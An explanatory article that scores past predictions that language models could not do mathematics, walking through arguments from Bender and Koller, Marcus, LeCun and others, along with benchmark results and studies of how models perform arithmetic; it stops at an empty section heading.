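# Predictions that language models could not do serious mathematics, and how they turned out

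## What counts as serious mathematics, and how can a prediction about it be scored?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over what could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. From 2020 onward, critics, forecasters, mathematicians and the researchers who build test sets for AI publicly predicted how far these models would get in mathematics, and many expected little. Some thought the models would keep failing at arithmetic, while others expected the limit to be competition problems, rigorous proof or new research.

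Models have since crossed several of those lines. In July 2025 two models reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. These results don't settle who was right in each case, because a 2021 remark about the models of that year differs from one about all future models, and "mathematics" can mean anything from long division to the Riemann hypothesis.

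### How a language model produces an answer

Each piece of text, or token, is a word or part of a word. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", for which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It generates a ten-line solution to an algebra problem the same way.

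The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the training software adjusts the network's internal weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge, including knowledge from any textbooks and solved exercises in the text. But pretraining rewards accurate prediction of the text whether or not the text is true, so the model also learns to predict common mistakes.

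Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes later and does reward being right. Developers give the model problems with known answers, let it write solutions, and reward the ones that pass a check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a detailed recipe for a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program checked only the final answer and the layout. Each solution then received a score:

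A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the solution's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose, ignoring layout, that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right solution then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes text like the right solutions more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions also grew much longer, though nobody had shown it worked examples at this stage. Models trained like this, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long working before they answer are called reasoning models. Researchers have not settled whether the training adds new abilities or mostly activates latent ones from pretraining, though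 some evidence cited in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) favours the second view.

The working that a model writes out is called its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrated its effect with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing a sample question with only its answer, but after seeing a sample with written steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so later steps can build on them. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots in place of the steps, or put the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps.

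In a tool call, a model uses outside software for part of a task. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues trained models to mark the calculations in their working, and a calculator then supplied the results instead of the model (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Many products now have tools built in, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with web access and other components.

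Lean is a programming language for formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, and the computer checks whether the proof establishes the statement exactly as written. The statement itself can still be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, includes two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But the code also lets a, b and c be zero, which makes the statement false because 0 + 0 = 0. The statement still compiles, even though it can't be proved.

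The post therefore lists four questions to ask of Lean code, especially code written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four when they certified Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They found that the Lean statement is the right one, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

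### Five levels of difficulty

Most predictions about AI and mathematics concern one of five levels, which form a rough ladder.

1. Arithmetic. Divide 1136975704 by −142121963. The answer is −8.
2. School word problems. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? The answer is 6. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 problems of this sort in a test set called GSM8K; each takes between two and eight steps.
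3. Final-answer competition problems. Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? The answer is 7: one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. This one comes from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released with *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*.
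4. Olympiad proof problems. Prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n. This opened the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, and is very easy by today's standards. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator is 1, so no whole number above 1 divides both.
5. Open research problems. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a faster way to search for the lowest point of a function. Does the search always settle there, or can it swing back and forth for ever? Nobody could prove an answer until 2025, when Ernest Ryu, working with ChatGPT, proved that it settles, as Quanta Magazine recounted in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

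A developer quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* estimated how long top human solvers need for problems in the middle of this ladder: about 0.1 minutes for a GSM8K problem, 1 minute for a MATH problem, 10 for an AIME problem and 100 for an olympiad problem. By comparison, Nesterov's question stayed open for 42 years.

Marking changes most between the third level and the fourth, from checking final answers to grading whole solutions. On MATH, a program compares the model's boxed answer with the correct one, using rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such checks "simple but brittle", since a right answer in an unexpected format can lose the mark. A final-answer score also can't by itself show that a model reasons correctly. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a model had reached the right answer to a school problem, and in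 two of them it had got there by coincidence. At the Olympiad, human experts mark each solution from 0 to 7. Even when a problem asks for a number or a formula, the marks depend on the rigour of the proof, as Epoch AI explains in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

A researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true, whereas an olympiad contestant knows that a solution exists and that a student can find it in a few hours. Research problems also vary widely in difficulty. Ryu thought the Nesterov proof was good enough for a top optimization journal even without the AI component, but the Riemann hypothesis is far harder, so anyone making a prediction about "research mathematics" needs to specify which kind they mean.

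People disagree about where serious mathematics begins. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues placed real problem-solving at the third level and contrasted it with "plug-and-chug" calculation. Five years later, Quanta Magazine classed even olympiad problems as puzzles with known answers. It seems fairest to score each prediction only against results at the level its author had in mind, because the levels are ordered by what people find hard, and models needn't master them in that order. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta Magazine that the models make basic errors that no trained person would, but also produce subtle and original ideas that are correct.

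### Three ways to read one sentence

Consider an invented remark from June 2023: "A language model can't win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad."

It might mean only that the models of June 2023 weren't good enough. On that reading it was true, and the gold-medal results of 2025 make it out of date rather than false.

The sentence might instead be a forecast about later models, and then the verdict depends on a deadline it doesn't state. The forecast held if the speaker meant the 2024 Olympiad, but it failed in July 2025 if the speaker meant any time before 2030. Forecasts that come with a probability are harder to score. Someone who gave a 10% chance to an event that then happened may have been unlucky, and it takes a run of such misses to show that the forecaster was too pessimistic.

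Or it might be a claim of principle: no system of this kind could ever do it. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, on one such belief, still around in 2025, that language models "could never go beyond their training data". One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of principle, but it can't be proved by existing models failing, however often they do. Read this way, the invented remark is refuted by the 2025 golds, unless the speaker can argue that a model trained with so much reinforcement learning is no longer a language model in the intended sense.

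The meaning of a claim often shifts as people repeat it. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, traced several cases. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that a simple program could alter reading-comprehension questions so that the systems of the day answered incorrectly. Later papers cited this as a fault of "current deep learning systems", although by 2019 newer models had halved the error rate on those questions. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference and found that none had tested a model released after the summer of 2019. An unqualified claim in a paper's introduction that language models cannot do something may therefore rest on experiments with a model two or three years old.

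The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman found the argument convincing if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it, but noted that no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language follows from it. Written mathematics seems to be such a task. If so, a correct proof from a language model doesn't refute Bender and Koller, and anyone who cited them to show that models would fail at proofs was going beyond their argument.

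### The verdicts, and what they depend on

Five verdicts cover the cases.

- Failed: what the prediction ruled out has happened, on the prediction's own terms.
- True when made but since overtaken: a claim about present systems was right at its date and no longer describes current models.
- Held: the deadline passed without the event, or the limit still shows up in current models.
- Undecided: the deadline lies ahead, or people who agree on the facts disagree about what they show.
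- Too vague to score: the words don't pick out any result that would count against them. "Models will never really understand a theorem" is an example, unless the speaker adds a test.

Findings about language models can go out of date quickly. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that models solved fewer MATH problems when they wrote out steps before answering. By October, Cobbe and colleagues had found the reverse on GSM8K, where a model trained to write out its steps solved 20.6% of the problems and one trained to give only the answer solved 5.2%. The GSM8K problems were easier and the models were trained differently, so the second result doesn't show that the first was a mistake. But it does show that the first didn't support the general claim that written steps don't help language models.

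To reach any of these verdicts fairly, a reader needs to know the prediction's date, its original wording (paraphrase tends to drop the qualifiers), and which system the author meant. For example, a prediction that a model will fail at long multiplication does not apply to a model with a calculator unless the author included calculators.

Test conditions, such as the number of attempts, time limits and human hints, can also change a score considerably. R1-Zero averaged 77.9% on the AIME with a single attempt at each problem, but scored 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI let it try each problem several times and took the most common answer. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* raised a similar point about the 2025 Olympiad: models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, as if a group of students had worked separately and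 handed in only their best paper.

With open problems, it is also easy to overlook how many problems people tried before one worked. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a prominent advocate of AI in mathematics, described the record to Quanta Magazine in early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A single success refutes a prediction of "never", but scoring a prediction about reliability requires counting the failures as well.

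## Why did critics expect a text predictor to fail at mathematics?

Most of the arguments against language models start from pretraining, which doesn't directly reward being right and doesn't connect the word "seven" to seven of anything. Some critics concluded that such a system could never acquire a certain ability, while others expected it to stay unreliable. Several experiments mainly documented the mistakes of models available at the time. Few of these arguments imply that language models can't do mathematics, though people often cite them together as if each one did.

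### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker wants to communicate. They conclude that because text contains only form, a system trained purely to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

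Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

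A second thought experiment is closer to mathematics. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without showing it what the programs output. The model should fail when asked to run a program, because the text of a program doesn't include what happens when a computer executes it. By the same reasoning, a model that has only read about sums shouldn't be able to do new ones, and Bender and Koller write in an appendix that even "three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model. Bowman may be right that the definition of meaning implies nothing about tasks carried out in text, but Bender and Koller did expect language models to have limits on such tasks.

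Bender and Koller's claim covers only "pure" language models, meaning systems trained only to predict text. They exempt systems whose training data goes beyond form. They accept that Java code could teach some meaning if it came with unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce, provided the developers equip the system to interpret them. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers seems to supply much the same thing, since its rewards come from outside the text. If so, the argument never applied to reasoning models such as R1, and their success at mathematics is not evidence against it. The argument does make a prediction about models that have only been pretrained, and how well those models do arithmetic determines whether it is right.

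### Rules that hold for every number

Long before chatbots, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different case in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), arguing that reasoning needs operations on variables. The rule x + 0 = x holds for any x, and someone who understands it can apply it to a number they have never seen. The neural networks Marcus studied learned from examples and did well mainly on inputs that resembled those examples. In one demonstration, the task was a very simple rule, copying the input, and a network trained on even numbers written in binary failed to copy odd ones. Every number in its training had ended in 0, so it kept producing a final 0.

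Marcus concluded that a reliable reasoner, human or machine, must represent symbols explicitly and operate on them. He allowed that a neural network might implement such operations internally, so his argument doesn't rule out neural networks doing mathematics. Its testable implication is that a network without these operations will fail outside the range of its training. The argument is hard to refute with a success, because if a network solves problems unlike any it has seen, a defender can say that it must have acquired the operations.

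### Small errors in a long answer

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned the worry about reliability into a formula. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department, he called language models "doomed" and put "reasoning, planning, math" on a list of things they are not good for. (An earlier slide, advertising Meta's image generator, imagined a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with a robot's help.) Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let n be the number of tokens. Then

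P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, roughly a page of text, the probability is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. LeCun added that only a major redesign could fix this.

If the model catches and corrects 99% of its errors before it finishes, only one token in ten thousand leaves a lasting error, and the probability that a 500-token answer contains none rises to 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The model still makes errors just as often, and they are still independent of one another. The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a model can't correct a wrong token later.

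A defender of LeCun could correctly reply that repairing errors at a fixed rate only postpones the problem. At 50,000 tokens the same model is back to 0.7%, so the share of errors that survive has to keep shrinking as the work gets longer. Mathematics is unusually favourable for this because many mistakes can be detected. A model can substitute a solution back into the equation, redo a sum another way, or restart a failed proof from the last sound line. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes how, when a hard checker such as Lean rejects a step, the system can back up or try a new one.

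The definition of e is also ambiguous. Read strictly, LeCun's definition counts only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, so it excludes mistakes that the model later corrects. This makes the formula harder to dispute, but e might then be tiny, and nobody can infer it from how often a model makes mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) identified two assumptions behind the formula: that each step has the same, independent chance of being right, and that models don't correct their own mistakes. They then measured how models perform on a task so simple that its length was the main difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written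 working, the chance that even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

LeCun's formula was too optimistic in one respect, because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but reasoning models didn't show the effect. They could also do far more steps in one go. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, whereas R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

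The compounding of errors that makes long answers look hopeless also means that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer answers. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error. That's about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue against counting every token equally in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). They estimate that roughly 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become more predictable as the text grows. A 500-token answer would then have 25 to 50 risky tokens. If each of those had a 1% chance of being wrong and the others were always right, the whole answer would be right 61% to 78% of the time, even if the model corrected no mistakes.

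LeCun has conceded part of this. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. He kept the conclusion, though, and PPC Land reported that he again called the models doomed at a New York University seminar in September 2025, two months after the Olympiad golds. In a debate with the physicist Adam Brown, LeCun's main objection to token-by-token prediction had little bearing on proofs. According to The Decoder, he argued that it fails in the physical world, while Brown pointed to Olympiad problems that weren't in the training data.

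Models do write long, correct solutions, so the argument has failed as a claim of principle about mathematics, unless reasoning models count as the major redesign LeCun asked for. It still holds for a system that can't catch its errors, which gets worse as its output gets longer. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) restates this narrower claim for a single unbroken chain of reasoning, under openly idealised assumptions, and finds that splitting the work into segments with resets suppresses the build-up of errors.

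### Multiplication, one node at a time

As evidence, LeCun cited *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri, Lu and colleagues, which describes a task as a computation graph. Each node is an intermediate value, and each arrow feeds a value into the next operation. To work out 7 × 49, a pupil computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6, computes 7 × 4 = 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts the 3 after the 34 to get 343. Each of those numbers is a node. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and its width indicates how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. The researchers could therefore measure how much harder one problem was than another and find the node where a model went wrong.

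When Dziri and colleagues asked only for the answer, ChatGPT got 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it had practised but did badly on larger ones, and training on written-out steps produced the same pattern. Training it far past the point where its scores stopped improving, which cost $50,000 for one run, didn't help either. GPT-3 failed in the way Marcus's argument predicts.

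Dziri and colleagues attribute the pattern to fragment matching. They took each value in a model's working, with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often that piece of the graph had appeared in the training data. Pieces from correctly answered problems had appeared much more often than pieces from incorrectly answered ones. For one problem size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. The models also learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from only the last digits of the two factors. These results suggest that the models were combining familiar fragments instead of following the method, though the main evidence is a correlation.

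The theoretical part of the paper adds a repair term to LeCun's kind of argument. Suppose a task applies one operation again and again. Each application goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong value returns to the right one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

and in the long run sₙ can't exceed c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, that ceiling is about 1%. With c = 0.5 it's about 98%, which rules out very little. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is far smaller than ε, on the grounds that a model holding a wrong value would reach the right one only by chance. This seems fair for a model that never looks back, but not for one that rechecks its work.

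The theorem therefore doesn't rule out language models doing mathematics, and Dziri and colleagues didn't claim it did. They wrote that transformers, the network design behind these models, "could be inherently limited" on such tasks without additions, and they recommended adding planning modules or methods that refine a first answer. Their test scores are for models from early 2023. The training experiment has wider significance because GPT-3 didn't learn a general method from imitating a very large number of examples. But R1-Zero learned from rewards instead of examples, so the finding is a poor guide to what reasoning models can learn.

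### The pull of likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the training task that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet, while the second has no special use.

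The researchers also had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter of the alphabet by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a natural sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Shifting letters is equally easy in both cases, so why should the message matter? McCoy and colleagues answer with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

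The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second is how likely that answer is as text in general. If the fit singles out one answer, the second factor makes no difference. But a trained network rarely narrows the candidates to one this way, and when several remain possible, the more familiar text has an advantage.

McCoy and colleagues argued that some tasks are harder for language models than others. In a section on what they were not arguing, they said they were not claiming that the models can't do the harder tasks. They mostly used plain prompts, though they knew step-by-step prompts could raise the scores, because they wanted only a fair comparison between two conditions. Anyone who cites the paper to show that language models can't do mathematics is ignoring that disclaimer.

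The prediction of uneven reliability held up in the first test on a reasoning model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. On a harder sorting task, in which all the words began with i, o1 again did better at alphabetical than reverse alphabetical order.

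That version of o1 dates from September 2024, and the result may not apply to the models of late 2026. If the effect persists, it should make research mathematics harder for models, because the right answer there is often something nobody has written before. It hasn't prevented models from finding new proofs, but it may help explain the strange basic errors that Schmitt noticed alongside their original ideas.

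### Puzzles that get longer

In June 2025, researchers at Apple extended the argument to reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the problems in training and researchers can't precisely adjust the difficulty. Instead, they used four puzzles that they could lengthen at will. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move.

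Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easy versions. Reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. Near the difficulty where their scores collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less working, though they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

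Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's test had therefore given models a score of zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Lawsen also calculated that a list of Hanoi moves would fill a 64,000-token limit at 12 or 13 disks. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen acknowledged that the output limit can't be the whole explanation, because most models collapsed before nine disks, and suggested that they had stopped early by choice.

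Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks, and defended the rest. They noted that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before length could be an issue. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

An independent replication supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on river crossings that could be solved. It easily solved crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the problem of output length by asking for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still failed at around eight disks.

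Five months after Apple's paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves. The system asked language models for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. *LEAD* (2026) explains that isolating the moves helps because a model that sees only the current position does not see earlier mistakes. The vote then catches many of the remaining errors. LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of correction, which here came from the surrounding software and not from the model.

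Shojaee and colleagues were right about how the reasoning models of early 2025 handled long mechanical tasks, after the researchers removed the impossible ones. Their suggestion of a general barrier to reasoning has held up much less well, since models reached gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems the month after the paper appeared. The two results are compatible because solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 easy moves without a mistake, while an Olympiad solution takes far fewer steps that are hard to find, and the solver can check them before submitting it.

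## Can language models do arithmetic, and why do simple errors persist?

Bender and Koller based their remark that even "three plus five equals" is beyond any pure language model on a small test. They gave those words to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had it continue the text five times. Four continuations gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number.

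The prediction was right about GPT-2, but its claim about all pure language models failed the same year. OpenAI tested GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, on 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind, with solved examples in the prompt and no calculator.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

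GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. A version with about a thirteenth as many weights got only half of two-digit sums right, so size mattered.

To check whether GPT-3 had simply memorised the answers, OpenAI's researchers searched its training text for the three-digit addition problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000. A similar search for the subtractions found 2 of the 2,000. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was calculating. This evidence is weaker, because a system that had memorised only the single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also miss carries. Even so, that method would work on new numbers.

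Bender and Koller's comparison with Java programs doesn't hold here, because the answer to a sum usually comes right after the equals sign, so a text predictor can be trained on many questions paired with their answers. The prediction was that GPT-3 couldn't complete the sum, so arguing that it doesn't know what eight is doesn't defend the prediction.

Marcus made a more careful claim with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests that a colleague ran for them in August 2020. Six were arithmetic. GPT-3 worked out that six frogs become seven if two leave and three join. But when the prompt put 15 trophies on a shelf, sold five and added one, it gave the total as 15 instead of 11. It also failed twice to track dolls that three sisters were giving each other. Marcus and Davis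 warned that the overall success rate was "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the tests to be hard and had dropped prompts that a game running on GPT-3 handled well.

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis concluded that "it might get your math problem right, but it might not". This was a fair description of GPT-3, but it no longer fits newer models on small sums. They also argued that more data makes a model more fluent without making it trustworthy. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed this kind of argument, citing an earlier test by Marcus in which GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. Small sums have roughly followed the pattern described in the post, in which critics find easy problems that a model fails, a bigger model solves them, and the critics move on to slightly harder ones.

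### How a network adds two numbers

One arithmetic prompt asked how many potential jurors remain when 38 of 60 leave. GPT-3 first gave a confused answer about a jury of twelve. The prompt had accidentally ended in a blank space, and once the testers removed it, GPT-3 answered 22. Marcus and Davis attributed the error to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens before the model receives it.

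Tokenizers also make arithmetic harder by the way they split numbers. A user explained in *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the company's tokenizer has separate tokens for strings of one, two and three digits. If it splits numbers from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 678 stays whole. To add the two numbers in columns, the model needs to line up 678 with 345, but the digits of 345 are split across two tokens. The model has to learn which digits each token stands for and which column each digit belongs in.

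Carries cause a different difficulty, because people add from right to left but a model writes from left to right. For example, 4555 + 5444 is 9999, but 4556 + 5444 is 10000. Changing one final digit changes every digit of the answer, including the first. Without a chain of thought, the model must work out every carry internally before it writes anything. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on numbers written backwards.

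Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. The researchers traced which internal features were active and how they affected each other, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. The other uses only the final digits, applying a learned rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

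The arithmetic that the network has memorised is therefore mostly the table of single-digit sums that children also memorise. It uses this table well outside arithmetic exercises. The same 6-and-9 feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. At one volume a year, the year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the model was using the feature to calculate the year.

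When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. So a model's description of its method is poor evidence of how it reached the answer. The tracing is limited too, because it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

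### Why long multiplication is harder

A rough estimate and the final digit are enough to work out 36 + 59, but not a long product such as 4827 × 6391. An estimate gives the first digit or two of the product, and the last digits of the two numbers give its last digit, but the middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the dependence out. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Then

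sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here cₖ is the product's digit in position k, rₖ is the carry to the next position, and the carry into position 0 is zero. For 12 × 34, position 0 has 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Position 1 has 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Position 2 has 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. For two four-digit numbers, the digit in position 3 depends on ten products and on all eight digits of the factors.

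The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers, showing it only questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but less than 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the last two digits and the first, then the third from the right, but never learned the four in between. A network with six times as many layers did no better. This may explain why training GPT-3 on multiplication helped so little in Dziri and colleagues' experiments.

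Either of two changes to the training fixed the problem. In the first, the training examples initially included written working, such as partial products and running totals. The researchers then deleted eight tokens of working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The model learned to do the missing steps internally and got 100% of the test products right. In the second, the researchers never showed the model written working, but they also trained it to predict the running total, sₖ + rₖ₋₁, at each digit. That raised accuracy to 99%.

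Both successful models had two layers, like the one that failed. Bai and colleagues found that in the model trained on disappearing steps, the first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collects the ones it needs. So a two-layer transformer can represent long multiplication, but ordinary training got stuck on a partial solution.

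*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that the distant digits only seem far apart because researchers write the numbers on a single line. In a two-dimensional grid, as on squared paper, each step of long multiplication uses only nearby values, and a network with 321 adjustable parameters can learn it. This is a good point about multiplication, but it offers limited help to a language model, which still receives its text as one line.

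Large commercial models have since improved a great deal at this task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers showed models ten solved examples, then asked them to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, got 33.2% right. GPT-5.5, tested by July 2026, got 98.5%, and 100% when it first wrote out the numbers from 1 to 100. On a separate arithmetic test, the two models scored 23.2% and 99.8%. The researchers warn that selection effects may have influenced these scores, because neither model lets a tester write the beginning of its answer, but such effects alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 65 percentage points.

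The counting's effect is surprising because a row of meaningless dots didn't help in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment. Many of the 2026 models did better after writing such filler, so extra computation without visible steps can now be useful.

### Simple errors in advanced models

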